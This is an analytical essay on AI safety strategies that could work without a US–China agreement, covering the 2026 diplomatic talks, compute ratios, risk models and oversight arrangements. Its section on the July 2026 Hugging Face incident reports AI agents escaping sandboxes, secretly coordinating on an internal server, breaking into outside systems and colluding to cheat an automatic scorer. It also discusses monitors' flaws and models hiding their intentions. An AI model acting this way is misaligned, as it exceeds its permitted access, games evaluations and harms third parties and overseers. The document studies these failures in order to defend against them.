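# Safety strategies that remain useful without any United States–China agreement on AI

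## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and how far apart they are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The United States and China dominate it. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow some months behind. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power. Many of the people who build AI think it could cause disasters, either through misuse or because its makers lose control of it.

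Some of those dangers would shrink if the United States and China agreed on how far and how fast to develop AI. They have no such agreement and may never reach one, so anyone in a government or company who is choosing safety measures now needs to know which measures are worth having without one.

Here, "agreement" means a binding commitment by both states to restrict AI development, with some way of checking compliance. Talks, hotlines and joint statements can exist without one. The distinction matters because the two countries talked often in 2026. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had met three times by the end of November, with a fourth meeting due in December, and AI came up every time.

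### What the 2026 meetings produced

Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described one fairly specific aim, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that the two governments had not talked directly about AI safety for two years before the visit. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

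The dialogue first met in September, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said it was held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That may not be the best place for it, because a trade channel makes it harder to discuss chip exports separately. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had suggested in May that talks might go better if the two sides kept chip exports for separate meetings.

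Xi's state visit to Washington followed, from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche made the case for such a channel. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he said, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would help, though how much depends on details the governments have not published. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

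The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Xinhua's account was compatible with Bessent's but more general. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, TechRadar's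 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The promised November round of the dialogue was scheduled for the 27th. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a speech earlier that month in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and to prevent misunderstandings. By 5 December, no public report had confirmed that the round took place or described any result. The meeting can't yet be counted as an achievement, but a week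 without news is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the Commerce Ministry announced the September round after the event, at a routine press conference.

The United States and China are also moving slowly on a related memorandum about crisis communications between their militaries. They agreed in September to sign it, but in November they were still working on the text, amid differing views within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

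None of this restricts what either country may build. The military understanding comes closest to a limit, but it covers only how armed forces use AI and includes no way for either party to verify that the other is complying. Talks like these might in time build the habits and contacts that a treaty would need, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

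### How each government answered the call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, but not halting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Trump opposed it, arguing that the United States was ahead and must not lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) takes this remark from a Reuters report.

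Trump later rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but a day or two afterwards he announced the joint guardrails because, he said, super intelligence might turn out "too super". He may see no conflict, since a deal between two leaders is different from global regulation. Bessent has been more consistent. He holds that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead.

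Xi came closest to giving a Chinese answer at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Chinese officials have kept to that position, speaking of shared risks and joint governance and objecting when Washington organises AI policy without them. Their published accounts of the September and November summits contain no offer to slow Chinese AI development, either alone or jointly with the United States.

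Amodei concedes that the rivalry limits how much American companies can slow AI development. If they slowed by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects could move ahead, with serious consequences for national security. How much they can slow without that risk therefore depends largely on the size of their lead.

### The lead, in months

A lead is how many months one side's best models are ahead of the other's. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average, and most other estimates are similar, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

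Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese company finishes an equal model in October and releases it at once. The release dates are five months apart, but the Chinese company was nine months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, and there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's figure, which gives a lead of about nine months. The extra two months are the author's personal estimate, and nobody has measured them.

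The gap also varies by kind of work, which an average does not show. In data that Kumari cites from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, several Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks. ChinaTalk judges that China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. A narrow gap there is a concern because the same skill is useful for breaking into computers and for building better AI.

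Part of China's progress comes from American models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Distillation is a cheaper but less complete way to copy a model. A developer asks someone else's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the same abilities without access to the weights. The American lead therefore depends partly on how well American companies protect their models.

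### Compute: 9 to 1, or 16 to 1?

The American advantage over China in AI is largest in compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to develop and run AI models. Published estimates of that advantage differ a good deal.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute at about 9 to 1. This compares national totals, which include the chips that cloud companies and other businesses use to run AI services as well as those that frontier developers use for research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gets about 16 to 1 by counting only the compute available to each country's leading AI companies, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

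Both figures can be right if the leading American companies have a larger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese companies have of theirs. The American share would have to be about 1.8 times the Chinese one (sixteen divided by nine). If the top American companies had half of all US compute, for instance, their Chinese counterparts would have about 28 per cent of China's. Differences in method between the two estimates may also explain some of the gap.

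Parrack also reports that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a much smaller lead than the national ratio of 16 to 1. The two figures are hard to reconcile exactly, but some of the difference is expected because several American companies divide the US total among themselves. The national ratio is useful for judging how much AI each country could use across its economy and armed forces, but the company ratio is the relevant one for a race between two companies. That ratio could shrink if Beijing pooled China's compute in one project.

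Comparing the two countries' compute is also harder because China rents some of its compute overseas. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres overseas, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The forecast came before new American rules in November aimed at both routes, so the ratio between the two countries' compute now depends partly on how well Washington enforces them.

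None of these ratios converts directly into time. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the one before, so even a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of only months or a little over a year.

### Four sources of danger

Safety measures differ in what they protect against, and it helps to keep four dangers apart.

A country can have accidents with its own AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The extreme form of such an accident is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

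American and Chinese AI systems can have the same accidents. Because AI agents work over the internet, a failure at a laboratory in either country could damage networks in the other. Neither government can inspect the other's safeguards.

Third parties can misuse AI, wherever it was made. Criminals might use a capable model to attack infrastructure, and terrorists might use one to help design a biological weapon. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release in 2026 to keep hackers from exploiting it. A developer can no longer withhold a model once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and alter it. Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, according to a count that Kumari cites.

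Lastly, AI could contribute to a war between the two countries. One side might mistake an accident for an attack, or act out of fear that the other was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Liao also said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start a war, so this danger is the hardest of the four to estimate.

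The 2026 talks address some of these dangers more than others. The incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a war, and the May protocol, if it exists in any working form, addresses third parties. Each country still has to prevent accidents with its own AI, and the talks offer at most an exchange of testing methods to help.

### Who can act

Without an agreement, what remains are unilateral measures: steps that one state, company or group of allies can take whatever the rival does.

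The two governments have the most power, since each can regulate the companies on its territory and decide what to export. But officials within each government can disagree. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views.

Companies decide when to train a model, how carefully to guard it and whether to release it. They can act within days, while a legislature may need years. They can also coordinate with each other, as Amodei proposes for companies in democratic countries, but no company can force its competitors in China to join.

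Allies of the United States matter because the AI hardware supply chain runs through many countries. In November, nine partner states, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, joined the United States in a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and infrastructure. They plan to form joint working groups that will also cover AI security. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" in AI.

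Other states have little influence over how fast frontier AI advances, but they choose whose models to adopt. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing courting them with open-source AI. Some host the data centres that Chinese companies rent. All of them can strengthen their own hospitals, banks and power grids against AI-enabled attacks without needing anyone's permission.

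## How to test whether a safety measure needs an agreement

Some safety measures help whatever the other country does. Others do little, or even do harm, unless the other country takes the same step. Five questions, asked in this order, help to tell them apart:

1. Which of the four dangers does the measure reduce: accidents with one's own AI, accidents with the rival's AI, misuse by third parties, or war?
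2. Does it work if the rival changes nothing?
3. Can the rival's response cancel it?
4. Does it cost lead?
5. Does it make a later agreement more or less likely?

The first two questions are often enough to judge a measure. A government can drop a measure that reduces none of the dangers, and without a deal it can't rely on one that does nothing until the rival acts too. The other questions are about how long a measure keeps working and what a government gives up for it. A measure that works today may stop working when the rival reacts, or use up months of lead that could have been put to better use. It may also help or hurt the chances of a treaty, and some dangers are hard to reduce without one.

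### Measures that work alone, and measures that don't

Some safety measures work without an agreement. A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is harder to break into, whether the attacker uses an American model or a Chinese one. A company that watches its own AI agents more closely will catch more of their misbehaviour. China can't undo either benefit by building AI faster, and neither measure has to reduce the American lead by much.

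Other measures work without an agreement, but only up to a limit. Withholding a dangerous model protects people until somebody else releases an equally capable one. The Institute for Progress estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. On that estimate, the United States had about four months to prepare. The size of a country's lead limits how much it can slow down alone, and chip controls work only to the extent that the rival can't smuggle chips or make its own.

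A third group of measures, such as a long pause or a cap on training, works only if both countries take part. If one country stops training more powerful models for several years and the other carries on, the other still builds the dangerous systems, and the country that stopped has less say in how they are built. Each country therefore needs some way to check on the other.

Threats of sabotage don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They require no agreement, but they work only if the rival believes them and holds back.

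### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some period a country faces a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident with its own AI, a 10 per cent chance of one with its rival's, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse and a 3 per cent chance of war. Suppose also that these dangers are independent, so that one happening doesn't change the odds of the others.

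The chance of escaping all four is then 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.746, which leaves a total risk of 25.4 per cent. (Simply adding the four risks gives 28 per cent. That is too high, because it counts the cases where two dangers strike more than once.)

| Invented case | Own accidents | Rival's accidents | Misuse | War | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 25.4% |
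| One side halves its own accident risk | 5% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 21.2% |
| Both sides halve theirs | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% | 16.8% |
| One side halves its own, and the rival's rises | 5% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 25.6% |

If one country halves its own accident risk, the total risk falls by about four percentage points. That is nearly half of the reduction from both countries halving theirs, so acting alone is well worth doing here. But even if one country eliminated its own accidents, the total risk would still be 17.1 per cent, slightly higher than if both had halved theirs.

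In the last row, the rival responds by cutting corners, which raises its accident risk to 15 per cent and eliminates the gain. The break-even point is about 14.7 per cent, so the rival's risk has to rise by almost as many points as one's own falls to cancel the gain. If the rival's risk rose only to 12 per cent, the total would be 23.0 per cent and more than half of the gain would remain.

### How rivals respond

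The best evidence on how a rival might respond comes from games and models, so it is a rough guide to what governments would do.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. The opponent's previous move mattered more. People were more likely to play unsafe after an unsafe move, and more likely to switch to safe play after a safe one.

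Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence for this effect was weaker, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. All of these patterns come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. Another important limitation is that a reckless player in the game endangered only themselves. Still, if countries behave at all like this, visible caution by one might encourage caution in the other, while a measure that leaves the rival further behind might make it less careful.

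A model of competing companies suggests that rivals offset part of the benefit of a safety measure. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI companies that each put half of their compute into research. When one cut its research to the level best for all three together, the other two slowed too, but only to 35 per cent. This achieved 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would have brought.

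In the model, rivals may respond to a small cut in speed by one company by either slowing down or speeding up, depending on how much the winner's prize is worth compared with what each company would have anyway. With three companies, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. Better safety research also makes speed less dangerous, so the companies race faster and lose 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. Governments have different motives from companies, but it would be sensible to expect some loss of this kind from any measure that makes racing feel safer.

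### Where independence fails

The invented example treats the dangers as independent, but real dangers are connected, so a measure can be worth much more or much less than this simple calculation gives.

Accidents can have a common cause, because American and Chinese companies train their models in similar ways and the same hidden flaw could turn up in both. If every accident came from such shared flaws, the two 10 per cent risks would be a single risk, and the total risk would be 17.1 per cent. Halving one's own accident risk would then not lower the total, because the rival's AI would still fail in every case where one's own had been made safe.

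Progress also spreads from one country to the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind, races at full speed and picks up much of its progress from the leader. One policy caps the leader's risk in any month, so when its AI becomes too dangerous, the leader slows down and moves the spare compute to safety research. In the model, this cuts the leader's own risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader late, when its AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. This happens even if the follower doesn't change its plans, so the policy fails the second question of the test.

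A different policy in the same model moves compute from serving customers to safety research. It doesn't slow the leader, and it lowers the global risk from 80 to 57 per cent. The starting figures come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and should not be read as estimates. The comparison still shows how a safety measure that reduces the leader's lead can backfire when one that preserves the lead helps.

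The benefit of a pause by the leader also depends on whether the follower's danger ends once the leader gets through the dangerous period. Gan assumes in the main results that it does, perhaps because the leader can use its AI to protect everybody. On that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, cuts the global risk from 80 to 29 per cent. If the follower's danger continues, the same pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. But if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk falls to 47 per cent. Sharing safety methods with a rival can therefore be in a country's own interest, provided the methods don't also make the rival's models much more capable.

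Finally, the risk of war is connected to the risk of accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes war more likely by speeding up military automation and adding to each side's fear of being overtaken. A measure that speeds up the race could therefore increase the risk of both war and accidents on both sides, even if it was meant to reduce one of them.

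### Five criteria for acting early

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. IFP assessed the idea and found the risks uncertain but serious enough to justify some preparation. It proposed five criteria for early policy:

- Target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
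- Slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- Keep costs low, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely.
- Avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- Avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The criterion about cautious companies and countries is the one most directly relevant when there is no deal, because a strict American rule then binds American companies but not Chinese ones. IFP thinks the United States may be able to enforce such rules at home today by threatening legal action. But it warns that this could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, which is also the concern behind the question about lead.

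The criterion about low costs helps less directly. IFP wrote it for a world where the risks never appear, but a low-cost measure that is useful anyway also makes sense when nobody knows whether there will be a treaty. Targeting only the most dangerous activities also helps a little, since a narrow rule should reduce the lead less than a broad one. The other two criteria, on spreading AI's benefits and on the misuse of regulation, are sensible advice for domestic policy and would matter just as much under a treaty.

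The criteria don't cover the rival's reaction, so anyone using them would have to consider it separately. Tighter chip controls, which IFP recommends, could satisfy all five and still push Beijing to invest more in its own chip industry.

### Four scenarios, and the case against three of them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, doubts that any combination of unilateral measures will be enough. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes four ways countries might respond to advanced AI.

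In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything that matters, and uses it to control AI development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", private companies lead and governments intervene little, much as in 2025. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI development slow by threatening to damage each other's projects, similar to a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

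MIRI rated each scenario on four dangers. One is lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

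MIRI doubts the US National Project because too many things would have to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, stop the technology from spreading to terrorists, avoid a war and keep control of an AI much smarter than its makers. It would then have to turn its technical advantage into power over other countries without anyone at home seizing that power.

MIRI considers Light-Touch both dangerous and unstable. It expects companies to fail to protect their models from foreign governments, and developers to publish models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It doubts that better defences could make up for this, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to stop. It considers Light-Touch unstable because it predicted that governments would get more involved once AI mattered for national security. That has begun to happen. IFP notes that the US government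 restricted the deployment of Mythos.

Threat of Sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to see their work and interfere. Those governments must also be able to act before a project gains a decisive advantage. MIRI suspects that meeting these conditions may take so much coordination that the result would resemble an Off Switch.

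The strength of these arguments depends largely on how hard it is to make very capable AI do what its makers intend. MIRI thinks that learning to do this may take decades and that loss of control is the default outcome. Someone who expects it to be easier would lower the ratings for loss of control, and the three scenarios without a halt would look less bad. The ratings are MIRI's own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each scenario.

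The table also compares the scenarios as if each had already happened. It rates a halt as safe once countries have agreed on one, but MIRI accepts that a halt would be difficult to implement and lacked enough political will in 2025. A government that sees little chance of a halt still has to decide what to do in the meantime. MIRI partly allows for this by saying that the real world will probably mix the scenarios, and that preventing the spread of dangerous AI technology would help both a national project and a halt. A government can therefore judge such a measure without first deciding which scenario it is in.

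### Does planning for no agreement make one less likely?

A plan that assumes there will be no agreement could make one less likely. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the American story of a race takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of this view, which holds that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the story is promoted mostly by people in the West, many of whom stand to profit from it.

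A government that starts by giving up on an agreement could also end up with weaker safety rules of its own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies use the threat of a foreign rival to argue against regulation. If beating the rival matters most, any rule that slows a domestic company looks like a mistake, and international initiatives shrink to statements of principle.

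How serious this is depends partly on whether China is already racing, which experts disagree about. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an accelerating race between the two countries. China's public behaviour can't settle the question, since a country with much less compute may look unhurried only because it can't go faster.

Sheehan also offers the best reply to the objection, an approach called "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two governments keep talking, share some methods for testing models and treat a binding agreement as a bonus. The talks matter because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards tend to assume the worst, which makes racing more tempting. Sheehan would keep safety out of any bargain over chip exports, since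 a country that improves safety only as a concession is unlikely to do it well. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

Rendall and colleagues reach similar advice from the opposite starting point. They want the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety work, and they object to racing. That objection applies only weakly to a measure such as closer monitoring of one's own AI, which threatens nobody and may reassure the rival. It applies much more strongly to measures meant to beat the rival or hold it back, and a government weighing those measures should consider the damage to later talks.

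Widening the lead is the hardest case to judge. IFP expects a longer lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Gan's two-country model gives some support to the idea that an agreement is easier between unequal rivals. A follower with little compute takes a long time to catch up after secretly breaking a pause, so the leader has time to notice and respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a follower that expects a smaller share of power also has less to gain from keeping its word. When the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the longest pause the two countries can sustain falls from 19 months to about 11.

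## Making one's own AI systems safer while the rival does not

A company or the government that regulates it can make the company's AI safer without any cooperation from China. The main benefit is fewer accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

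The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server. They used the same server to reach the internet, and from there they got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a research model the company never planned to release did most of this. A safety check before public release would therefore not have caught it.

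| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages during training, and reached the internet | One internal team saw some of this late in the month |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of the internal server and overloaded it | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Lost their message board when the server was rebuilt | Security staff fixed the flaws they had found, and testing resumed |
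| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Unaware of the break-in |
| 13 to 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | Learned of the attack when Hugging Face announced it on the 16th, but not who was behind it |
| 19 to 21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | Traced an alert to its own agents and said so publicly |

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. By the time it realised what had happened, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, for more than a week nobody could have told Beijing who was responsible. Preventing accidents at home therefore also slightly lowers the risk of war.

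OpenAI asked two nonprofits to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models and assesses the risks they pose, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

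The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within four hours of the first message on the new board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the exercises. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to reject answers that came from cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

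The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is mildly reassuring, but it also means that a hard test and a lot of computing time were enough to lead to a serious break-in without hostile intent. Of the exercises the agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI limited the investigation considerably. Three people spent six days on its premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July and had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the break-in. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, complained that the investigators couldn't run the main model involved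 and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the records, although a version of it had taken part in the attack. METR and Redwood took no payment. Their account of that week is fairly solid because it draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts, but it can't show how common such behaviour is at OpenAI.

Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping from sandboxes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Chinese developers train their models in similar ways, so they have probably had such incidents too.

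### What safeguards do, and how much speed they cost

Monitoring is the safeguard that would most obviously have helped in July. OpenAI now runs simple detectors on its models' internal activity. When a detector finds something suspicious, it alerts more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's written reasoning and its actions. If those systems report a serious breach, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to get better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

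Monitoring AI models takes a noticeable but bearable amount of extra compute. It uses about 20 per cent as much as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't said how much of its work it monitors. If it monitored half, it would need about a tenth more compute than it uses to run its models.

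OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its systems, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Two weeks is about a twentieth of a nine-month lead. A long hold on the largest run would use up much more of that lead.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. It depends partly on models writing down what they are really doing, and OpenAI's research has found that monitoring can lead a model to hide its intentions. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring last summer and found several flaws, and OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its main safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

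Alignment research tries to make AI behave as its developers intend, so there is less misbehaviour to catch. It mainly reduces accidents. Some of it takes very few resources. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the software from its commercial coding product, along with that product's instructions, which tell them to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. But clear instructions don't guarantee good behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it in much more capable models. Deeper research takes scientists and compute that a company could otherwise use to build stronger models, although Gan's two-country model suggests that the lead need not shrink if the compute would otherwise have been used to serve customers.

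Testing before release protects mostly against misuse, since it shows whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a bank. It does less to prevent accidents, because a company's own staff may use a model for months before the public gets it. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers also need safeguards for this internal use.

METR later examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change within months. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that examining a whole company at regular intervals works better than testing a single model when it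 goes on sale.

Tests before internal use probably slow AI development more than tests before release. Delaying a release costs a company revenue, but its engineers can still use the new model to build the next one. Delaying internal use holds up that work as well. The company can recover some of the time by letting staff use the model early under close monitoring.

Incident reporting barely slows development, though it takes staff time and can be embarrassing. It helps other developers avoid the same accident and helps victims find out sooner what happened to them. The United States has no good system for it. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams pointed out that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate an incident like the one in July. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony; until one exists, outsiders will learn only what the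 company agrees to show them.

### Outside evaluators with an office in the building

Companies have an interest in judging their own safeguards favourably. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

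In October 2026 Anthropic went further and let six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, work inside the company. They got Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

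METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a later risk report, so outside evaluators can help against misuse as well as accidents. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026). The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners work for a government and get their powers from law, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Days before the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets, two people familiar with the talks said in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s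 call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions.

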